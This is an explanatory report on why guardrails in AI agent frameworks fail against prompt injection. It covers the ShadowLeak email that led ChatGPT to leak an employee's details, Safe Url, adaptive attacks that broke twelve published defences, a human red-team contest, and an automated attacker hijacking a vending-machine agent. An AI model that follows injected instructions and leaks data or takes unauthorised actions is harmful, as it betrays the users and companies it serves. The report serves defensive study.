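# Why guardrails in AI agent frameworks fail against social engineering, reframed requests and attacks that cross trust boundaries

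## Agents, guardrails and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read mail, search the web, edit files, run commands or send data. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, checks the actions it proposes and carries them out. An agent's safety comes partly from the model's training and partly from guardrails, which are any checks or limits that the harness places on what the agent reads or does. Guardrails commonly fail when a harmful request looks legitimate enough to pass, or when several steps that they allow individually cause harm together.

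An agent acts on its own mistakes, while a chatbot's mistakes take effect only when somebody acts on them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, revises its plan as results come in and repeats, with people checking far less often than the system acts. An error or a deception can therefore affect many steps before anyone notices.

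*How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, sorts the risks by where they start. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness; the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for; or an outsider may attack through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses. Prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent serve an attacker's goal, mostly comes from outsiders, who sometimes persuade a user to pass it on. Model misbehaviour is a separate problem with its own literature, though a firm limit on what an agent can reach restrains a misbehaving model as well as a deceived one.

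### The agent loop

Suppose a company's AI assistant can read an employee's mail, open company files and send messages in the employee's name. The employee asks it to go through the inbox and answer whatever it can.

The harness first assembles the input from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the three tools and the employee's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the new mail. The harness checks whether it may run that call, runs it, appends the messages to the input and queries the model again. One message is from a customer asking when an order will ship, so the model proposes opening the orders file. The harness checks that call, opens the file and appends the contents. The model then proposes a reply with the shipping date, and the harness checks again, perhaps by showing the employee the draft, before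 sending it. The loop ends when the model generates an answer for the employee without requesting another tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The harness, not the model, executes each action, so software could refuse any action before it runs. Each new input begins with the entire previous input, until the history grows too long and the harness condenses it. Once the harness has appended a stranger's email, that email is part of the input for every later decision in the task, including decisions about unrelated files and messages.

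A trust boundary is a point where text, data or authority passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. The mail assistant has at least five:

- The employee's request enters the input. The employee has wide authority but not unlimited authority, and may paste in text that somebody else wrote.
- Incoming mail enters the input. Anyone who knows the address can write here.
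- Company files enter the input. They are confidential, and they are not always trustworthy either, because a shared file may contain a supplier's or a customer's text.
- A proposal from the model becomes an action under the employee's authority.
- A message leaves the company, after which nobody can call the data back.

Security engineers call a place like the inbox a source and a capability like sending a sink.

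### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Databases once had a weakness that looks much like prompt injection. Applications query them in a language called SQL, and carelessly written applications pasted whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a query, so a visitor could type a command into a field meant for a name. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

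David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models offer no obvious place for such a fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

Harnesses label the text they send to the model. In Codex, as Bolin explains, every item in the initial input has a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. But the labels reach the model in the same stream as all the other text, and only training makes the model give them weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds rather than by its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey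 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

Developers can also try to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. A model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and in a conventional model the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the harness has marked as data, which marks the token's role in a way that an email cannot forge. Averaged over the open models tested, with no training against attacks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45% to 36% on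 another. Many attacks still succeeded, because a model can receive a reliable mark and still follow instructions in the marked text.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that a gap of some size has to remain in models of the conventional kind. Part of the proof concerns a guessing game. Someone draws an internal vector, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and a detector must say which. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

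$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie. At TV = 0 the distributions coincide and the detector can only toss a coin. At 0.9 it errs 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only at TV = 1, when the distributions do not overlap at all. For raw embeddings the overlap is plain, since both kinds of text use the same words. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in context, the proof assumes an overlap and does not derive it. The theorem also gives no rate: it rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention and is compatible with a model that fails very seldom. What it leaves untouched is software outside the model. If a separate policy engine decides which tool calls may run, and the model's internal state does not control that decision, the theorem does not apply.

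### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is indirect when it comes through content that the agent reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term when developers mostly worried about what users might type. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, explains that the application joins outside text to the user's request, and the model misinterprets part of that text as an instruction. The text can come from an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool.

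OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering, the model's equivalent of a phishing email. A message to the mail assistant could, for example, present a request for a confidential file as routine business. OpenAI also warns against broad instructions, and the employee gave one by asking the assistant to answer whatever it can. A stranger's message would be much less able to misdirect the assistant if the employee had asked it only to tell one customer one shipping date.

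Direct injection arrives through the user's own message. Writers disagree on whether the user must also be the attacker. Microsoft defines it that way, but Anthropic applies the term to a case where an employee innocently ran a prompt written by someone else. Defining direct injection by its route is better for studying guardrails, because a harness records which channel a text came through but usually not who wrote it.

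In a jailbreak, by contrast, users try to get round the model's own rules, for instance to obtain content that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, insists that it differs from jailbreaking because it attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training. The terms are still used loosely, and Ho's Microsoft article, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, calls the direct attack a jailbreak.

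Training a model to refuse dangerous topics does little to protect the mail assistant, because the company installed it to open files and send messages. These normally permitted actions are wrong here because a stranger, rather than the employee, wanted them done.

### Filters, permission systems and sandboxes

Guardrails fall into three families, which coding agents divide further into some ten separate mechanisms.

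| Family | What it inspects | When it acts | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Text | Before the model reads it, or before the user receives the output | Scores each incoming email for hidden instructions |
| Permission system | A proposed action | After the model proposes it and before the harness runs it | Asks the employee before a message goes to an outside address |
| Sandbox | The files, network connections and processes that the agent's code tries to reach | While the code runs | Exposes one folder and blocks all network traffic except to the mail server |

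Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. Anthropic runs a similar check on tool results before they enter the model's context, and notes that a small, fast model can do this. Permission systems range from fixed rules to user consent. Microsoft says that Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it. A sandbox works without having to judge what text means. Code in the sandbox cannot leak a password that the harness never put there, no matter who is behind the attempt.

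Each family of guardrails works with partial information. A filter screens an email before the model has proposed any action, so it cannot take into account what the email will lead to. By the time the permission system checks a proposed message, that message looks like any other, and the harness may have no record of which text prompted it. The sandbox enforces its limits regardless of the email or the proposed message.

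### Probabilistic checks and deterministic limits

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which lower the likelihood of an attack but may not catch every instance, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed, even in a system that contains a language model. Filters are probabilistic, and Microsoft described the deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem. Sandboxes are deterministic. Permission systems can be either, and a confirmation prompt has elements of both, because the harness can ask every time but the person who answers will sometimes get it wrong.

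Small error rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses one malicious email in a hundred and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred malicious emails gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a model since superseded, roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with a hundred adaptive attempts. These rates are good for a model, but they don't guarantee safety for a company whose assistant reads mail from anyone.

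The same rule can be a soft or hard constraint, depending on where the developer puts it. Google's guide for agent developers uses the example of a shop's agent that must never refund more than the order total. If this rule is written into the model's instructions, it is a soft constraint that an injection can bypass. Code outside the model can compare the two amounts and will reject a refund larger than the order total every time.

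Deterministic limits constrain only what they cover. The sandbox in Codex applies to the agent's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside providers must enforce their own guardrails. A limit can also work as designed and still permit harm. Suppose the company allows its assistant to write only to people who have written first. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would still let the assistant send a confidential file to a stranger who wrote to ask for it.

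*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) therefore combines the two kinds of defence. Microsoft does the same in its guidance for developers, advising them to design on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

### The confused deputy

That reply is an example of a problem Hardy described in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on a shared computer. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

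No single check had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

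The mail assistant is a deputy too. A stranger cannot open the company's files, but the assistant can, under the employee's authority, so a check that covers only whether the assistant may open a file will pass. Hardy's compiler had a fixed place in its code for each kind of output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's decision to open a file, however, depends on its whole input, which mixes the employee's words with the stranger's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what the system can do, since they cannot count on keeping malicious text out.

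David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whichever party supplied the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the mail assistant, this rule stops the leak, but it also stops the reply about the shipping date, because the customer who asked has no right to open the orders file. To send that reply, a company has to let the assistant use the employee's authority while a stranger's text is in the input, and then needs another way to limit what that text can cause.

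## A persuasive email to ChatGPT and the limits of input filters

In 2025 outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting but could lead ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to a server an attacker controlled. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints the email as an example of how injections have changed. Early ones often simply ordered a model to do something, and this often worked. As newer models became harder to fool this way, attackers began to include reasons for following their instructions.

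The details match ShadowLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and Radware had not seen anyone exploit it. Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that writes reports by searching the web and, if the user connects one, a mailbox.

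The email placed its harmful request among routine office tasks. It gave the data transfer an official purpose and claimed that the assistant was already authorised. Formatting hid the instructions from the employee, so the pretext only had to work on the model.

In OpenAI's tests, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear on a new-employee process. OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials or results for any other request. The request was broad and concerned the same subject as the attack email, so looking up an employee's details could seem like part of the task. The 50% rate therefore applies to one well-matched pair of email and request, and is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT leaked data in ordinary use.

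*SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies prompt injection attacks, gives two reasons why social pressure works on models. Models learn people's susceptibility to it from the human writing they train on, and later training reinforces their tendency to be cooperative and helpful.

### What a filter can check

OpenAI reports that input filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because spotting a malicious email has become the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

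Suppose the mail assistant receives a message saying that the head of finance has approved sending the orders file to an outside auditor. A filter can check whether the message came from the domain it names, whether it contains hidden text and whether it resembles known attacks. These checks are worth having. Hidden instructions are suspicious whatever their content, and a filter that looked for them might have stopped the ShadowLeak email without assessing any of its claims. But an attacker can make the same claims in visible text. A filter can't verify from the email alone that the head of finance approved sending the file, because the only evidence there is the sender's word.

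Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested filters on claims like this. They generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair asserted some prior authority, such as a company policy that allowed the assistant to reply, while the other made an ordinary request. They then measured the probability that Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, would score a randomly chosen authority email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. The two versions they tested achieved 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would achieve 0.5.

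That result is less damning than it looks, because Prompt Guard was built to detect the vocabulary of known attacks, and neither kind of email contained any. A filter trained on these pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of authority, but it would then also flag the true ones, which offices depend on for everyday work.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the difficulty precise with a short proof. Take two situations that look identical to the agent, including the results of every check it can run. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. Since the agent receives the same information, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*:

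$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) + P(\text{legitimate request blocked}) = p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

Training can change *p*, but the two error rates still add up to 1, as they would for a person with the same information. The proof does not show how often such pairs occur, which depends on the checks available. If the finance department records its approvals in a system that the harness can query, the two situations no longer look identical. Asking the user or verifying the sender's identity cryptographically can distinguish other pairs, though each method covers only some claims.

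An assistant often doesn't need to detect a lie, because the user's request already shows what it should do. If the user asked only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't send anything, whoever approved it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B such a request, and it still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those claiming authority, a difference of about four points. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injection, did worse, replying to 85.1% and 88.2% respectively.

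Newer models did much better when the user stated the limit explicitly. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined a task that the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of 100 scenarios, but in none once the user had said that external communication needed sign-off. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. A filter that reads only incoming mail has no access to such a rule, but the harness could apply it to every outgoing message.

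### How much wording and position matter

OpenAI's case does not show how much the pretext contributed, because OpenAI reports no test of the same request in plain wording. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) made that comparison on a small scale. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model, and worked through 20 office tasks. In each task, one tool returned a result with an injection attached. The injection's wording changed, but the harmful action stayed the same.

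The injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%) with authoritative wording and in 5 of 20 (25%) with neutral wording. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in nineteen (p = 0.054), just short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.05). Rashidi calculates that about 28 trials per wording would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The statistical test also treated the two groups as unrelated although they used the same 20 tasks, which probably made it less sensitive.

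So the gap is suggestive but unproven. Rashidi's injections also used a cruder kind of authority than the email to ChatGPT, because they resembled urgent system notices rather than a colleague's letter. Other framings worked too. An appeal to helpfulness succeeded in 55% of trials, and wording that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. A filter that looked for commanding language would have missed the neutral injections, which still worked in a quarter of trials.

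Larger experiments suggest that the effect of wording varies widely. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, the claim of authority made a difference of only three or four points, though the neutral emails also contained requests. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), with 1,800 trials on three newer models, found that wording mattered far more than the structure around it when an attacker tried to plant false memories in an agent. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, compared seven principles of human persuasion over 3,780 runs and found that the most successful one varied by model. A filter tuned to the kind of persuasion that works on one model may therefore be poorly suited to another.

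Rashidi also varied where the injection appeared, attaching it to the result of one of the agent's first five tool calls.

| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Much of the decline came from runs that ended before the agent reached the injection. No task required more than three tools, and the agent often finished with fewer. Among the runs that did reach it, the share in which the agent followed it also fell, from 12 of 18 to 4 of 7 and then 2 of 7, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection at any position, but in 9 of its 20 runs with the injection in first position, it called no tools and so could not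 have seen the injection.

Since 12 of the 18 successes came from the first tool result, Rashidi proposes screening only that result as a low-overhead defence, but notes that an informed attacker could target a later one. The proposal suits agents with short tasks, but it would leave hundreds of results unscreened in a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

### Source, sink and the capped refund

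OpenAI concludes that a system should limit the damage a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will make threats or falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The employer provides rules and training but expects some lies to succeed, so a separate computer system caps how much the worker can refund. The cap works without anyone having to work out which customers are honest.

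OpenAI uses source and sink analysis to decide where such limits belong. An attack needs both a source and a sink, so a developer can stop it by blocking either one. In the ShadowLeak case, the source was the inbox and the sink was the ability to open a web address. Deep Research can hardly do its job without reading mail from strangers, so the source has to stay open. OpenAI therefore put a check at the sink, meant to keep potentially dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data from happening silently.

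The comparison with a worker leaves out some protection that people bring to the job themselves. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* points out that a fast-food worker who hears a strange request can stop and ask the manager, while a model tends to make the decision itself. The essay recommends that a drive-through agent handle food orders and escalate everything else. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would have in the same position, but by Schneier's reasoning an agent needs both those controls and a substitute for the worker's hesitation.

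### What Safe Url covers

When an agent opens a web page, the site receives the full address that the agent requested. An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to put private data into the address. Safe Url is OpenAI's check for this kind of leak, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how it works.

OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. If it is, the agent can load the page, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it isn't, the system either prompts the agent to try another way or warns the user.

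OpenAI gives two reasons not to rely on an allowlist of reputable sites, although one would be simpler. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an approved address can lead to an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than any list could hold, and they would learn to click through the warnings after frequent false alarms.

An address containing one employee's personal details would almost certainly be missing from the index, so Safe Url should catch a leak like the one in the ShadowLeak case even when the email has fooled the model. Software can look up an address in the index without judging whether the sender is honest. OpenAI applies the same check to searches and page visits in Deep Research and to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its AI browser. The apps that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks for consent.

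OpenAI's guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check can still contain false information or further instructions to the agent. The mail assistant's reply to a stranger, with a confidential file attached, would leave through a different sink and need its own check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported this type of leak to OpenAI in 2023, calls the mechanism a significant improvement. It also notes that small leaks remain possible and that every OpenAI product has to adopt the mechanism. An earlier version of it was missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

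When the address is not in the index, the user may have to decide whether to trust it. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. Users have context that a filter lacks, because they know what they asked for. But they may not know whether an official-sounding compliance service is real, and people who see many such warnings tire of reading them.

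### One weakness in many copies

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with social engineering. It argues that scams exploit human inattention and trust, which training can address, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts that responsibility to users, or at least makes the failures seem acceptable. Safe Url partly answers this objection by putting most of the burden on software, but its warnings still leave some of it to users.

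Scale weakens the comparison further. A con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be warier, but copies of a model share their weaknesses, so an attacker can reuse a message that works. Some messages also work across different models. Korgul and colleagues found that injections that succeeded against GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models they tested, succeeded against the others 82.5% of the time on average. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model refine emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then sent the best ones unchanged to other companies' models, where between 63.3% and 92.6% succeeded.

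Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though the company is optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly can keep reducing the risk. Scale also helps the defender, because an improvement to one model protects every copy. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company used in training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against only 0.05% of that attacker's direct injections.

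Other evidence points to much better resistance. Willison reported in June 2026 on a public challenge in which people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. Willison still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

An experiment with an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows how caps hold up against such an attacker. OpenAI let GPT‑Red practise on a simulated copy before attacking the real one. GPT‑Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent never went below its $0.50 minimum price, but that minimum was too low to prevent a loss on expensive stock and didn't restrict orders or cancellations.

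A refund cap has a similar gap if it applies to each conversation separately. If the cap is $50, an attacker who repeats one successful message in 10,000 conversations can collect $500,000 without exceeding it. An agent that serves many people at once also needs a cap on total refunds.

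## Twelve defences and thirteen models under determined attack

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises each attempt in response to it. For example, someone whose malicious email fails to manipulate the mail assistant can write again with a different story. Most published tests of defences omit adaptive attackers. Testers run a fixed list of known attacks with and without the defence and report how far the attack success rate falls.

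In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences in this way. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of the defences, but rose above 90% for most of them under the new attacks. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies and universities. The models they used are now old, so the individual rates are out of date, but their criticism of how people test defences still applies.

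### How an adaptive attack works

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, because a system that relies on a secret design fails once somebody learns the design. Nasr and colleagues made the same assumption for language models. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Image recognition has a similar history. Researchers published defences against doctored images at leading conferences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks.

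All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Four families of attack differ mainly in how they produce the candidates:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internal values which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable on text.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that come closest.
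- Search methods have a language model vary the most promising texts, generation after generation.
- Human attackers do all of this by hand.

For each defence, the team chose the methods it expected to work best, so no defence faced all four.

### Four kinds of defence

| Kind | How it works | Attack success rate under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds wording that tells the model which text or task to give weight to | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
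| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ every case tried, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| Filter | Has a separate classifier flag unsafe text | Prompt Guard 94%, Model Armor 90%, Protect AI 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel every case tried, MELON 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend against prompt injection. The tests also differed between defences, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

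Spotlighting marks the input so that the model can tell outside text from trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work and some tool results contain injections. The benchmark's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95%.

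The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, whose training alone already limited the fixed attack to a 5% success rate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so most of the apparent protection came from the underlying model. The 95% figure also has an exception in GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. That is a real improvement, but not enough to rely on for protecting a company's files.

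Prompt Sandwiching emphasises the user's task, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. This is a design error, because the emphasis helps an injection that presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in the task.

Training did little better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against the ordinary Llama model on which Meta SecAlign was built, it succeeded in every scenario. Successful attacks typically needed 37 attempts against Meta SecAlign and 14 against Llama, so the training mostly slowed the attack. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks throughout training did help there, and OpenAI used GPT‑Red in roughly this way.

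MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If both runs propose the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it. On Llama, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it had information about how MELON worked. Keeping the method secret would have helped somewhat, but MELON's designers had published it.

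The twelve defences did not include designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because the attacks could not have worked against those designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What the filters cost

The results for filters are the most useful to a developer, because Nasr and colleagues also measured how much legitimate work the agent still completed. These are the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

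| Filter | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median attempts when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and resisted the search best, but it cut the agent's completed work by about half. Prompt Guard had little effect on either the agent's work or the attacks. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office procedure, so a filter faces the same trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian derived for real and invented approvals.

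The search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger writing to a company would usually lack. People without the score still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

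When a filter decides which requests get extra protection, any harmful request it misses goes without that protection. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first used a classifier to score each request and gave extra protection only to the suspicious ones. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and protected every request.

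### Five hundred people and one search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each pairing an office task with a harmful action. Participants wrote text to plant in a tool result, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They beat every challenge and found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

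At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The comparison slightly favours people because it sets the combined results of a group against a single run of one program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the program.

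Most individual attempts still failed. In a challenge with MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% when MELON was off. MELON was an excellent defence measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, but it failed to keep every attacker out.

The term "attack success rate" is used for two different measures. The search results above give the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, while competition results usually give the share of all attempts that worked. The same defence can score 95% on the first measure and 1% on the second, so a company needs to know which one a vendor is quoting.

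### Why fixed tests mislead

GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack in every scenario, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of them. Testing with only the fixed attack would have made the model appear not to need a defence.

Fixed test sets become outdated because they contain attacks that worked on earlier models. Many developers train on those attacks, so a good score may show only that a defence blocks attacks it was trained on. In most of machine learning, a test set represents future cases because both come from roughly the same source, but an attacker picks the cases that the defence handles badly. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is robust.

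An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a fixed list of prompts allows, and learns from the responses. Bayoumi and colleagues separated these two effects in a study of jailbreaks on two small open models. An attacking model got ten attempts at each harmful request, and its success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher than that of a fixed test. They then hid the replies on a sample of 100 requests, so that the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed. It still defeated the undefended model on 70 requests, compared with 72 when the replies were visible. With the researchers' own layered defence in place, it succeeded on 41 requests with the replies hidden and 48 with them visible. Most of the rise therefore came from repeated attempts, and less informative refusals would not have helped much. The attacker was itself a small model, though, and a more capable one might learn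 more from the replies.

A fixed test can also lead to the wrong choice of defence. On one of the two models, Spotlighting and a short safety reminder seemed similarly effective in the fixed test, where attacks succeeded 7% of the time against Spotlighting and 8% against the reminder. With ten adaptive attempts, those rates rose to 31.3% and 16.3%. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a persistent attacker can argue a model out of treating part of its input as data, but has less to argue against when the defence is a plain safety obligation.

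Newer and larger models follow the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed disguises had almost stopped working on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that most of the remaining successful attacks were adaptive.

### Defences that made agents easier to hijack

In April 2026, Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* that some defences may be worse than none. They tested six defences on agents doing simulated banking work, using four types of injection and 576 scenarios for each combination of model and defence. On Qwen3-14B, the most robust of the nine open models they tested, attackers hijacked the undefended agent in 81.94% of scenarios. The rate was higher with each of the six defences, ranging from 82.99% to 88.72%.

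Prompt Sandwiching added six hijacked scenarios out of 576, which chance could easily produce. Spotlighting added 39, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the model, but the hijack rates alone don't establish the cause. On the other two models for which they compare defences, attackers already succeeded more than 97% of the time, so a defence could do little to make things worse. All nine models were small, and Qwen3-14B completed only 37.5% of the users' legitimate tasks under attack, so it is a poor guide to the models that companies deploy.

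The human contest produced some similar results. With Spotlighting on, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. This comparison is even looser, because participants could apply what they had learned from one challenge to the next. Together, these findings are a good reason to test a defence on the model that will use it, but they are only weak evidence that defences generally backfire.

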